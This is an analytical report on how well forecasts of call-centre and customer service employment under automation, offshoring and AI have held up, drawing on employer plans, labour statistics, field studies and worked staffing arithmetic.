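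Calls to HMRC have since fallen to 29.1 million in 2025–26, about 23 percent fewer than three years earlier, according to *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* (2026) from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. HMRC met its target for answering calls for the first time since 2017–18. The average wait was 12 minutes 35 seconds, much shorter than in 2023–24 but still more than double the wait in 2018–19.

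HMRC correctly forecast that calls would fall, but the fall came about a decade later than it expected. Automation doesn't account for all of the fall, because HMRC also had more money for its phone lines, and customers who get through the first time have no need to ring again. In ICAEW's survey, mostly of tax agents, respondents rated HMRC's responsiveness 2.8 out of ten, slightly lower than the year before. HMRC now aims for 90 percent of interactions to be digital or automated by 2029–30, and it put the share at 78 percent in 2025–26. This is a forecast of adoption, and it could come true without any change in the number of advisers.

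### Crediting AI for job cuts

Companies have reasons to attribute job cuts to AI. It makes them look efficient and saves them from admitting that they hired too many people or lost business, which would make them look badly run. Klarna was preparing to sell shares when it told investors in its filing that the fall in staff came from a decision to reduce headcount and from "leveraging AI". Salesforce attributed its smaller support team to software that it sells, so the announcement also promoted that software.

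Some of the jobs may have been easy to cut anyway. Liz Miller, an analyst at Constellation Research, said in Communications of the ACM's *Automating Call Centers with AI* that AI was replacing jobs that "probably shouldn't have existed" if contact centres had been efficient. If so, AI prompted savings that managers could have made earlier.

Companies can also have an incentive to understate automation. Siemiatkowski said that the 2024 announcement had made people angry with Klarna, and the company talked more about human service afterwards. A company may play down automation to customers or a trade union while emphasising it to shareholders. More useful evidence comes from figures that the company would find hard to adjust for its audience, such as counts of agents that include contractors, the number of enquiries, and customer waiting times.

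### Which cases become known

Press reports are a poor sample of employers' plans. Suppose that 100 companies set out to replace service agents. Twenty succeed, and half of those announce it. Ten fail so visibly that newspapers report the reversal. The other 70 cut a few posts or none, and the press doesn't cover them. A reader would find 20 cases, half of them successes, although only a fifth of the companies succeeded. If fewer of the successful companies announced their results, the same reader could conclude that nearly every plan fails.

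Klarna drew attention for both its success and its supposed reversal, and Commonwealth Bank made international news over 45 jobs. Surveys of service leaders also cover companies that never made an announcement. In one such survey, Gartner found that a fifth of leaders had cut agents because of AI. HMRC's record is also informative because the National Audit Office reports on its customer service every year, whether the results are good or bad.

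### How many plans were met

| Plan | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC: fewer staff by 2014–15 as phone demand falls | Staff cut; demand did not fall; 2,400 people recruited | Met in part |
| HMRC: fewer staff after 2021 as customers move online | Personal tax staff down 4% by 2023–24; calls fell later | Met in small part |
| Klarna: 700 fewer outsourced agents from 2024 | Klarna reported the reduction; a few thousand agents remained in 2025 | Met, on Klarna's word |
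| Klarna: 2,500 employees by May 2026 | About 2,800 at the end of 2025 | Probably met in part |
| Commonwealth Bank: 45 redundancies in 2025 | Withdrawn within weeks | Not met |
| IBM: up to 7,800 jobs replaced by 2028 | A couple of hundred by 2025 | Not yet due |
| BT: about 10,000 jobs replaced by 2030 | No separate count | Not yet due |
| Klarna: under 2,000 employees by 2030 | About 2,800 at the end of 2025 | Not yet due |

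Five of the plans have come due. Employers met three in part and dropped one. The fifth concerned people who worked for other companies, and the employer says it met that plan in full, but no outside count confirms this.

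## Forecasts that call centres would disappear

Klarna's 700 agents worked for outside contractors, as does much of the world's call-centre workforce, often in another country. If call centres disappeared, many of the lost jobs would be in cities such as Manila and would not appear in US job counts or on a client's payroll. In the 2000s economists warned that rich countries would lose this work to poorer ones. From the mid-2010s forecasters expected automation to replace call-centre workers in rich and poor countries alike.

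### Jobs that could move abroad

The best-known early estimate came from the Princeton economist Alan Blinder, who concluded in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007) that companies could move 22 to 29 percent of US jobs abroad, either immediately or within a decade or two.

Blinder sorted occupations with up to three questions. He first asked whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States, as farmers and child care workers do. If not, he asked whether the worker had to be near the rest of the team. Reservation agents don't, so their job was among the easiest to move abroad. If the team had to be together, as in factory work, he asked whether the whole team had to stay in the country. He and a research assistant then scored every job that could conceivably move on a scale up to 100, giving telemarketers and telephone operators 95. His estimates ranged from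 28.9 million jobs, counting scores above 50, to 37.8 million, counting scores above 25.

These scores were personal judgements. A human resources professional independently rated the same 799 occupations, and the two sets of ratings agreed on whether a job could move at all in 587 cases, or 73 percent. Among the jobs that both raters thought could move, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.38.

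Blinder split customer service representatives into four equal groups, from easy to impossible to move offshore, because some worked by phone and others travelled to meet customers. But the paper puts the whole occupation at 516,925 workers in 2004, about a quarter of the 2.25 million that BLS counted in 2008. Blinder may have divided the total by four twice. If so, his highest estimate left out more than a million customer service jobs.

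Blinder wrote that he was not estimating how many jobs would actually move, though in a talk that November he said he expected offshoring to become "a very large phenomenon". Forrester, which Blinder cited, did make such an estimate, forecasting that the US would lose about 3.4 million service jobs to offshoring by 2015. Nobody can check this forecast because no official count of offshored jobs exists.

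Blinder's offshorability scores had almost no correlation with BLS's growth projections for 2004–14, and he suggested that the most offshorable jobs might grow more slowly than BLS expected. Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared the scores with job growth in 414 occupations over the following decade and found no relationship. But the share of people working from home had risen most in the jobs with the highest scores. Ozimek concluded that companies had mainly used the new technology to employ remote workers within the US.

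Ozimek worked for Upwork, a freelance-hiring website that gained from enthusiasm about remote work. His result also doesn't show that few jobs moved abroad. If demand for call-centre work grew faster than average, companies could have sent much of the extra work abroad while their American workforce grew at a normal rate. A later survey described on the economics site VoxEU tested for harm more directly and found that being in a job that could be moved abroad had few statistically significant effects on wages or layoffs.

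### Forecasts for the Philippines and India

India was an early centre of offshore call-centre work, but the Philippines overtook it as the largest employer about 15 years ago, according to Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*. Both countries count these jobs as part of business process outsourcing, which also includes payroll, claims processing and other office work that companies contract out.

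In 2016 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, estimated that 89 percent of Philippine outsourcing workers were at high risk of automation. Its report *ASEAN in Transformation* put the figure for all Philippine workers at 49 percent. UN News' *As robotics advance in South-East Asia, investment needed to build skilled workforce* (2016) reported that the risk applied to the next couple of decades and that mass displacement was "not imminent".

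Philippine outsourcing employment then grew every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million, according to industry figures that Rogelberg reported. The ILO's 89 percent estimate could still prove right, since its two decades run to about 2036, but a student who avoided call centres because of it would have missed ten years of hiring.

ILO specialists revisited the question in April 2026 and put only 3 to 4 percent of jobs in countries such as the Philippines at greater risk of complete replacement by generative AI, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Philippines among ASEAN countries most affected by AI at work, report finds*. Much of the drop from 49 percent is probably because the new analysis separated jobs that AI might replace entirely from the much larger group in which it might take over some tasks.

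HfS Research, an analyst firm that specialises in outsourcing, made employment forecasts that can be checked against outcomes. It divided workers by skill, assumed a growth rate for each group, and subtracted the jobs it expected automation to remove. Its *Automation Impact* (2016) predicted that India's IT and outsourcing workforce would shrink by 14 percent by 2021, while the Philippine one would grow by 8 percent. HfS expected India to lose 640,000 low-skilled jobs and gain 160,000 higher-skilled ones (domain-b, *Automation to reduce about 14% of IT sector jobs in India*, 2016). It thought the Philippines was safer because so much of the work there consisted of talking to customers.

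| | 2015, HfS estimate | 2021, HfS forecast | 2021, industry association's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.4 million | 2.9 million | about 4.5 million |
| Philippines | about 1 million | about 1.1 million | about 1.4 million |

HfS was right that the Philippines would do better than India relative to its size, but it forecast far too few jobs in both. It predicted a fall in India, where jobs rose, so assuming no change would have been more accurate. Nasscom, the Indian association, may count some firms that HfS left out, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 1.6 million. Most of the Indian workers are in software and IT services, so the total doesn't show how the country's call centres fared.

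HfS Research softened its forecast a year later. *Automation to impact 750,000 low skilled Indian jobs* predicted that jobs would fall by about 10 percent in India by 2022, and from 16 million to 14.8 million worldwide. The Indian figures in The Hans India (2017) add up to about 3.2 million jobs in 2022, but Nasscom counted about 5 million that year, so the revised forecast missed by even more than the original. HfS had assumed that adoption of automation would grow exponentially, although it also reported that barely half of users were satisfied with the software.

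Events at the time made the forecasts look reasonable. MIT Technology Review's *India warily eyes AI* cited a newspaper analysis that India's seven largest IT firms would lay off at least 56,000 people in 2017. But it also reported that Infosys, one of those firms, had used automation to free 11,000 of its 200,000 employees from repetitive tasks and moved them to other work. A forecast that equated saved labour with lost jobs would have included all 11,000 as job losses.

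### Predictions that the end was near

In the late 2010s, the consultants França, Vandor and Zaffalon reported in *Why Call Centers Will Not Disappear as Soon as You Think* that about 1 percent of employed Europeans worked in call centres. The forecast in their title has held up, since worldwide call-centre employment kept rising until the end of 2023.

After the release of ChatGPT, people made bolder predictions with nearer dates. In 2024 the head of Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, told the Financial Times that there might be minimal need for call centres within about a year. This was wrong about employment, since the Philippine outsourcing industry alone still had close to 2 million workers in 2025. It was closer to right about what machines could do, as the best models did well on simulated support tests by the end of that year.

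Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that customer support jobs would be "totally gone". In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) compared this remark with continued growth in the Philippines. Altman gave no deadline, so the growth doesn't prove him wrong.

In 2025 Matthias Goehler of Zendesk, which sells customer service software, told Communications of the ACM that AI would replace 80 percent of human work in digital channels, such as email and chat, within a year or two, and in phone calls within about three to five years. The first deadline falls in 2026 or 2027. Liz Miller of Constellation Research said in the same article that she was not yet seeing headcount drop. By then, however, worldwide call-centre employment had started to fall.

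Forecasts like Goehler's often start from the difference in cost. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says a call costs $2 to $10 with a human agent and pennies with an AI agent. It attributes the delay in automation mainly to the technology not being good enough yet. Gartner forecasts that by 2030 AI will cost more than $3 per resolved issue, which implies a much smaller saving.

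### Share prices as a forecast

Investors also seemed to expect trouble for call centres. Shares in Teleperformance, the world's largest call-centre operator, fell steeply when Klarna announced its AI assistant in February 2024. Share prices can fall steeply when investors expect something much milder than the disappearance of call centres, though people often read such falls as a forecast of that outcome.

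Suppose an operator earns €100 million a year and pays it all to shareholders, who want a 9 percent return. If they expect profits to grow by 3 percent a year for ever, the company is worth

100 ÷ (0.09 − 0.03) = €1,667 million.

If they come to expect no growth, it is worth 100 ÷ 0.09 = €1,111 million. The shares would lose a third of their value even though nobody expected the company to shrink.

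Share prices also depend on profits rather than jobs. The chief executive of TaskUs, another outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. An operator that had to pass that saving on to clients could lose profit faster than staff, while one that kept it could cut staff and see its shares rise. Teleperformance, now called TP, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions. A low share price is therefore some evidence that investors expect AI to hurt outsourcers, but it can't be checked against the number of agents employed.

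### Worldwide decline and Philippine growth

In October 2026 the workforce data company Revelio Labs published the broadest available count, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It found that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had been lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, going back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries and was steepest in the most recent quarter.

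The Philippine industry association nevertheless reported about 60,000 more workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Both reports can be true, because employment can grow in one country while the total falls. If the world had 10 million call-centre workers at the peak, a 5.3 percent fall would be 530,000 jobs. With 60,000 more in the Philippines, the other countries together would have lost 590,000.

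The two counts also cover different workers. The Philippine figure includes everyone in outsourcing, so some of the growth could come from accountants and software staff. Revelio counts call-centre jobs specifically, and it relies heavily on online professional profiles, which cover some countries better than others. It corrects for this, though perhaps imperfectly.

Philippine growth has also slowed. The industry added about 100,000 workers a year on average between 2016 and 2025, so 60,000 is well below its usual pace. Revelio found that call-centre employment across middle-income countries as a group had stalled or declined since the release of ChatGPT. Sharma (2026), in *QA*, reports that Jamaica is trying to recover 10,000 outsourcing jobs and that its industry association has turned to its founding president for help.

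Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the Philippines. He argues that AI makes each contact cheaper, so companies buy more of them and hire more people. He also cites falling unemployment between 2021 and July 2026, from 9 to about 5 percent in the Philippines and from about 7 to 6 percent in India. These rates are very weak evidence about call centres, because outsourcing employs only about 2 million of roughly 50 million Filipino workers, and unemployment would have fallen anyway after the pandemic year of 2021. If Slok were right, call-centre employment should also be growing worldwide, but it isn't.

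### Whether AI caused the decline

Revelio Labs found that call-centre employment in middle-income countries moved in line with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT was released. Afterwards, other white-collar employment kept growing, but call-centre employment did not. The timing makes AI an obvious possible cause. A general slump would have affected both, so something specific to call centres probably changed, but comparing trends can't show what it was.

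The payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen is a stronger test for the United States. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, compared the groups within the same company and month, and found a 13 percent relative decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs.

A relative decline is easy to misread as the share of jobs lost. Suppose a company's young service agents fall from 100 to 80, while its young workers in the least exposed jobs fall from 50 to 46. The agents are at 80 percent of their old number and the others at 92 percent. Since 0.80 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.87, the relative decline is 13 percent, although the number of agents fell by 20 percent. If the second group had grown, the same 13 percent could describe a much smaller loss of agents. In the study, the number of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 6 percent between late 2022 and July 2025.

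The study also found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to carry out tasks rather than to help them learn or check their work. This is the pattern to expect if AI were replacing beginners. But the finding covers all exposed occupations together, not call-centre work in particular.

In 2026 the labour economist Gad Levanon looked at individual occupations, using the BLS survey of employers. To avoid blaming technology when a whole industry was shrinking, Levanon split the growth of each occupation in each industry into parts:

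growth = industry effect + occupation effect + remainder.

The occupation effect measures how an occupation did compared with the average job, after allowing for the industries that employ it. For customer service representatives, it fell from +3.2 percent a year in 2015–19 to −4.2 percent in 2023–25. Levanon left out 2020–22 because the pandemic distorted those years.

Levanon's explanation is that these jobs are "codifiable", meaning that a company can specify the work as a procedure and check the result. An agent who no longer handles routine enquiries may have little work left, whereas a manager who loses the same share of tasks still has to make decisions and answer for them. Several of the results fit this explanation. Employment of records clerks fell while that of operations managers grew faster, and employment of computer programmers fell while that of software developers grew. Two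 popular AI exposure scores did much worse. Their correlations with employment growth across 29 groups of white-collar jobs were +0.28 and +0.05, whereas a score that predicted job losses should have a clearly negative correlation.

Codifiability is less impressive as a prediction because Levanon applied it after seeing which jobs had declined. Employment of general office clerks barely declined, and employment of secretaries went from shrinking to growing slightly. Levanon suggests that earlier automation had already removed the secretaries' routine work, but admits that this explanation came after the fact. He also accepts that offshoring or a change of job titles could produce the same figures, and that his method can't show that the change began with generative AI.

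Offshoring is the rival explanation best supported by the data, at least for the US. Filipino agents earn between about $243 and $1,948 a month, compared with an American average of about $2,866. Philippine outsourcing grew from roughly 1.3 million workers in 2019 to nearly 2 million in 2025, an increase almost twice as large as the American loss of customer service representatives over the same years. Offshoring explains the more recent losses less well. The US lost about 130,000 of these jobs in the year to May 2025, and the 60,000 jobs that the Philippines added in 2025 would account for less than half of that loss, even if all of them had moved from the US. Other countries may have taken some of the rest. But moving a job abroad doesn't reduce the worldwide total, so offshoring alone can't explain Revelio's 5.3 percent worldwide decline.

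A **post-pandemic correction** would explain why the decline began when it did. One reader replied to Levanon that companies had hired too many service and administrative staff between 2020 and 2022 and would have cut them anyway, but AI gave them a better way to explain the cuts. The industry adjustment can't rule this out. However, a correction should end once companies are back to the staff they need, and worldwide employment was falling faster in 2026 than in 2024. The US also had about 350,000 fewer customer service representatives in 2025 than in 2019, before the pandemic hiring began.

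US interest rates rose from near zero in early 2022 to over 5 percent by mid-2023, shortly before call-centre employment peaked. The clearest evidence that they affected call-centre jobs comes from lending, where Levanon blames part of the job losses on a collapse in the number of loans. A drop in lending also reduces the number of borrowers who call their bank. But higher rates should have hurt other office work as well, and call-centre employment kept falling after the Federal Reserve began to cut rates in September 2024.

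When the worldwide decline began in 2024, the best AI models completed fewer than half the tasks in a simulated service test, so they are unlikely to have taken over enough work to start it. AI may still have caused some early losses, because companies can leave posts empty in the expectation that it will soon do the work, or cut agents to pay for it, as Gartner's analyst described. By 2026 the models were far better and the losses were larger. AI therefore explains the recent falls more convincingly than the first ones, but no study has yet measured how much of either it caused.

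Levanon's forecast will help to test this. He expects each new release of the employer survey, starting in 2027, to show a deeper decline in clerical work. He also expects three occupations that were still growing or roughly flat, including claims adjusters and cost estimators, to start shrinking within two to three years. If clerical employment levels off instead, the case for a temporary correction will look much stronger.

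## Why jobs did not follow the technology

American customer service jobs grew while telephone menus and early chatbots spread, and worldwide call-centre employment began to fall before AI models could do much of the work. Jobs didn't track the technology in either period, because what machines can do is only one of the things that decide how many agents a company needs:

agents needed = customer contacts × share handled by people × time per contact ÷ working time per agent.

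*MaxContact Highlights ‘Perception Gap’ Between Stable KPIs & Rising Customer Frustration* describes a survey of 300 British contact-centre leaders in which the average call length was 7.8 minutes. At that length, the hypothetical call centre's million contacts a year would take 130,000 hours if people handled them all, or 1,300 hours for each of its 100 agents. The agents would spend the rest of the working year on training, breaks and waiting for the next call.

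Now suppose that machines settle 40 percent of contacts, total contacts rise by 30 percent, and the contacts left for people take 25 percent longer. The company needs

1,300,000 × 0.60 × 9.75 minutes ÷ 1,300 hours = 97.5 agents,

which is only 2.5 percent fewer than before. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the example | Contacts | Handled by people | Minutes each | Agents needed |
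|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 million | 60% | 9.75 | 97.5 |
| AI helps agents settle 15% more contacts an hour | 1.3 million | 60% | 8.5 | 85 |
| Remaining contacts take no longer than before | 1.3 million | 60% | 7.8 | 78 |
| Total contacts don't grow | 1.0 million | 60% | 9.75 | 75 |
| Machines settle 76% | 1.3 million | 24% | 9.75 | 39 |
| Machines settle 76%, no growth, no extra time | 1.0 million | 24% | 7.8 | 24 |

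The same technical advance also removes a larger share of people's remaining work the later it comes. When machines go from settling 40 percent of contacts to 50 percent, people lose a sixth of the work they had left. When machines go from 80 to 90 percent, people lose half of it.

The equation counts agents wherever they live, so a projection for one country also needs the share of agents who work there.

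### Growing demand

The longest-running evidence that growth can outweigh automation comes from office work. Hunt and Hunt split the rise in US clerical jobs, from 14.3 million in 1972 to 18.4 million in 1982, into the same three parts as BLS's projection for 1995. One part is the change in staffing ratios, where the effects of office technology should appear.

| Source of new clerical jobs, 1972–82 | All industries | Finance |
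|---|---|---|
| Growth in total employment | +3,029,000 | +424,000 |
| Faster growth of particular industries | +625,000 | +457,000 |
| Changes in staffing ratios | +466,000 | −138,000 |
| Total | +4,120,000 | +743,000 |

In their summary, Hunt and Hunt round the gain from staffing ratios down to 450,000. Nearly three-quarters of the new jobs came from general growth, which a study of office machines would not have considered. In finance, probably the heaviest user of the machines, falling staffing ratios removed 6.9 percent of the 1972 jobs, but clerical employment rose by 37 percent.

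The split is arithmetic and doesn't identify causes. It also ends in a recession year, when factories had laid off production workers. The layoffs raised clerks' share of the remaining staff even at factories that had hired no clerks, so the positive figure for staffing ratios may be too high.

Automation can create some of the growth itself by making a service cheaper, as it did when cheaper branches led banks to open more of them. But the response has to be large to save every job. Suppose that a contact costs $8 with a person, close to the average that Gartner reported in 2019, and $1 with a machine. In the example, the remaining contacts take 25 percent longer, so each now costs $10. The average cost falls to

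0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $10 = $6.40,

or 20 percent less than before. To keep all 100 agents, contacts would have to rise by a third. Cheaper help is unlikely to achieve that alone, since few people want a billing problem just because it has become easier to report one. Most of the increase would have to come from new customers and new services.

In an October 2025 survey, 55 percent of service leaders said they were handling more customers with a stable staff (Gartner, 2025). Handel, writing for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, notes that a growing population usually raises demand for labour even while productivity improves.

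### Easy requests go first

Companies usually automate their simplest requests first, so the share of contacts that machines settle overstates the share of work they remove. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, sets out the arithmetic for companies' internal reviews of software projects, and it applies equally well to customer service:

share of old working hours kept by people = share of cases kept × (average time for those cases ÷ average time for all cases).

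If machines settle 80 percent of cases, but the remaining 20 percent always took twice the average time, people still work 40 percent of the original hours. Those remaining cases may also take longer than they used to, because someone has to work out what the machine has already tried. If that adds 50 percent to the time each case takes, people work 60 percent of the original hours.

Checking and maintenance take time too. Canale calculates how many staff would be needed for a workload that originally occupied 140 people if people still handled about 23 percent of cases. The number ranges from 44 to 169, depending on how much effort goes into hard cases, checking, corrections and upkeep. The inputs are invented, so the range isn't evidence of what usually happens, but it shows that the share of cases automated doesn't by itself determine whether the workload rises or falls.

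The evidence that real contacts are getting longer is mixed. Calls to the UK tax authority became 21 percent longer as more taxpayers went online, but the average in the MaxContact survey stayed at 7.8 minutes for a year. The example's assumption of 25 percent is therefore generous.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 647 service workers at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, covering 680,676 chats in August 2024. Taobao's owner, Alibaba, randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standardised requests, while they continued to answer the other chats themselves. The remaining 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent.

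Chats became shorter on average, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within a week. But ratings fell substantially for chats the AI was eligible to handle. Workers could rescue a chat when the AI had hit a technical problem it couldn't solve. They did much worse when they were called in because the customer was already annoyed, partly because they put less effort into those chats. Stepping in earlier worked better, but someone has to watch the chats to do that, which uses up some of the time the AI saves.

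Wang and colleagues also found that the supervising workers gave more attention to the chats the AI couldn't take. This is another reason saved time may not lead to job cuts, since the company can spend it on better service.

### Slow and partial adoption

Alibaba developed its agent in May 2024 and gave it to all its service workers on 1 September. The narrow range of work the agent could do limited its effect much more than the speed of the rollout did. Standardised requests made up less than 10 percent of the company's chats at the time.

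In general, the share of contacts that machines settle is itself the product of several shares. Suppose that a machine could settle 80 percent of a company's contacts, the company has connected it to the systems behind 60 percent of them, and 80 percent of customers are willing to use it. Machines then settle

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 38 percent.

The same multiplication can also produce a sudden change. If all three shares rise to 90 percent, machines settle 73 percent of contacts, and the work left for people falls by more than half.

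Offices adopted computers slowly for similar reasons. Hunt and Hunt cite a 1983 survey by the equipment maker Honeywell of 1,264 secretaries at workplaces with at least 100 employees, in industries that handled a lot of information. Fewer than half had an electronic typewriter with memory, a word processor or a personal computer anywhere in their part of the office, and fewer than a quarter had one at their own desk. The market research firm IDC estimated that savings on labour over five years usually covered no more than half the cost of installing an office system, so companies that bought one had to justify it by better work rather than fewer staff.

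Some customers will also insist on talking to a person. Gartner predicts that by 2028, rules guaranteeing access to a human will raise the number of contacts handled by people by 30 percent. In the example, that would increase the number of agents needed from 97.5 to 127. Gartner's record with such forecasts is poor, and this one depends on laws that governments may not pass, but such a rule could outweigh a large technical improvement.

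### Helping agents instead of replacing them

AI can reduce the need for support agents even if it resolves no customer contacts by itself. The best-known study of this, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 support agents at a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States. An assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

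The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Its budget covered a limited number of users, and only two people ran the training sessions, so agents on the same team started at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare changes in the work of agents who had the assistant with changes in the work of those who did not yet have it. Managers chose who went first, which might have biased the comparison, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

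| Measure | Before | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +15% |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +15% |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −8.5% |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points, statistically insignificant |
| Issues resolved per hour, least skilled fifth | – | +36% |
| Issues resolved per hour, most skilled fifth | – | no gain |

New agents also learned faster. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as colleagues with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled agents' chats got slightly worse, perhaps because the suggestions distracted them or made it easy to put in less effort. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) also reports signs, from another experiment at Alibaba, that AI suggestions disrupted the work of top performers.

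With a 15 percent gain, the same work needs 13 percent fewer agents (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). An estimate based only on the length of chats would give a fall of 8.5 percent, because it would leave out that agents also handled more chats at once. For written chats, "time per contact" in the staffing equation should therefore be an agent's working time divided by the number of chats, not the time each chat stays open.

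Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on whether the company then employed fewer people. It could have cut staff, taken on more customers, or hired cheaper beginners now that they learned so quickly.

Working time per agent, the last term in the equation, gives small teams a little extra protection. A call centre needs some spare staff because calls arrive at random. A common rule, which *Forecasting time series of inhomogeneous Poisson processes with application to call center* (2008) explains, is

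agents on duty = *R* + *θ*√*R*,

where *R* is the number of agents the calls would keep constantly busy and *θ* is larger when the company wants shorter waits. With *θ* = 1, calls that would occupy 100 agents need 110 on duty. If the calls fall by 75 percent, the company needs 30, which is 73 percent fewer. A team whose calls would occupy four agents needs six, and after the same fall in calls it needs two, a reduction of only 67 percent. In a large call centre this hardly matters.

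### Two opposite forecasting errors

A forecaster can know exactly what machines will do and still get jobs wrong. Suppose that contacts grow by 6 percent a year, the share that machines handle rises by 4 percentage points a year, and nothing else changes. A forecaster who predicts the machines' progress perfectly but holds contacts fixed will get jobs wrong. So will one who waits until year 10 and assumes that job growth over the next decade will match the last.

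| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 100 | 134 | 179 | 240 | 321 |
| Share handled by people | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Agents needed | 100 | 107 | 107 | 96 | 64 |
| Forecast with contacts fixed | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Forecast from past growth in jobs | – | – | 107 | 111 | 115 |

The forecaster who assumed the number of contacts would stay the same predicted a 40 percent loss of jobs by year 10, but jobs had grown by 7 percent. The forecasts for clerical work by Roessner and by Leontief and Duchin contained a milder version of this error, which biases forecasts towards job loss whenever demand is rising.

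The forecaster who relied on the trend did well at first but missed the downturn. Jobs peaked in year 8 even though the technology didn't speed up then. A four-point drop in the human share of contacts was a small part of people's work when they handled 90 percent of contacts, and a large part when they handled 40 percent. Jobs start to fall once the human share is shrinking faster, in percentage terms, than contacts are growing. A forecaster can't tell from a job count how close that point is, because the count is much the same a few years before the peak as a few years after it. Hunt and Hunt faced this problem in 1986, when the clerical share of employment had just stopped rising.

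A modest amount of automation is also enough to produce the falls in employment seen so far. Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its peak. If contacts had grown by 10 percent since then and each took as long as before, automating 14 percent of the work would account for that fall.

### What would remove the protection

Demand would stop protecting jobs if it stopped growing while automation continued, as Handel points out about online shopping and warehouse workers. Official job statistics don't count customer contacts, so there is no direct measure of whether this is happening. Gartner's 55 percent suggests that demand was still rising at most companies in late 2025, but calls to the UK tax authority have fallen by about 23 percent in three years. Demand would have to grow a great deal to offset a high rate of automation. If machines settled 76 percent of contacts and the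 rest took 25 percent longer, total contacts would have to more than triple to keep 100 agents employed.

Intercom, which developed the customer service agent Fin, put Fin's average resolution rate at 67 percent in March, rising by about a point a month, and said that Fin was also taking on more complex questions. ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn* gave an average of 76 percent in June, for more than 12,000 customers, and Salesforce (2026) gave the same figure in September, shortly after buying Fin. A rise of nine points between March and June is much faster than the rate Intercom reported, so the two averages may not cover the same companies or count the same things.

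These figures come from a vendor, cover companies that chose its product, and combine easy and hard questions, so the average can be high even when most hard questions still go to people. The best available figure for hard requests comes from the simulated bank support test of early 2026, in which leading models resolved about a quarter. If that rate approached Fin's average, the work left for people would shrink quickly and would no longer be mainly long, difficult cases.

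Fin costs $0.99 per outcome, according to Macha, another software vendor, which checked the price in October 2026. Dividing monthly pay by the 833 contacts that each agent in the example handles gives a rough comparison:

| | Cost per contact |
|---|---|
| Fin, October 2026 | $0.99 |
| Filipino agent, wages only | $0.29 to $2.34 |
| Average American agent, wages only | $3.44 |
| Generative AI in 2030, Gartner's forecast | over $3 |

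At today's price, Fin is much cheaper than an American agent but not always cheaper than a Filipino one. This fits the pattern so far, as call-centre employment fell first in rich countries. The comparison is incomplete because wages exclude managers, offices and equipment, and Fin's price excludes the cost of connecting and maintaining it. Offshore agents' jobs will be safer than they look now if prices rise above $3, as Gartner predicts, but low wages will protect them much less if prices fall.

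Employers' plans suggest that some of the protection is already weakening. In October 2025, 20 percent of service leaders had cut agents because of AI. By April 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that 31 percent had made AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff or planned to by early 2027. The figures aren't directly comparable because the second includes plans. It may matter more that 63 percent were reducing frontline staff by not replacing people who left.

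Handel expected attrition of this kind to slow the decline of an occupation. The effect may be small in call centres, where about 60 percent of agents leave each year, according to industry estimates that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. At that rate, a company loses about 5 percent of its agents each month. It could cut its staff by 13 percent, the whole labour saving from an AI assistant, in under three months by not replacing agents who leave.

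## Which forecasters did better, and how each kind erred

A forecast of service jobs has to get demand, technology and adoption roughly right, and different kinds of forecaster tended to get different parts wrong. Among forecasters whose records can be checked, official statisticians did best, though they beat simple rules only narrowly, and industry analysts did worst.

| Forecasters | What they predicted | Usual error | Size of error | Cases behind the verdict |
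|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official statisticians | Jobs in each occupation, about ten years ahead | Too little change, above all in declines | For 2018: 11% too low for customer service representatives, 36% too high for ticket agents, 81% too high for telemarketers | Seven service forecasts; five national rounds |
| Academic modellers | Clerical jobs under office automation; later, which jobs were at risk | Losses too large and too early | Clerical share several years late in reaching the forecast level | Two job forecasts, one hard to check; three tests of at-risk scores |
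| AI researchers and inventors | When machines could do a job | Whole jobs too early, some separate skills too late | Two years to over four decades | Two individuals; one survey question |
| Industry analysts | Adoption, savings and job losses | Too much automation | Ninefold for the share of contacts automated; a third too few Indian outsourcing jobs | 15 main forecasts, five of them unscorable |
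| Employers | Cuts to their own staff | Smaller or later than planned | A few months to about a decade late; one plan dropped | Six plans that have come due |
| Sceptical labour economists | That clerical jobs would hold up | Right at first, then missed the decline | Office support jobs down about 14% between 1980 and 2022 | One forecast old enough to score |

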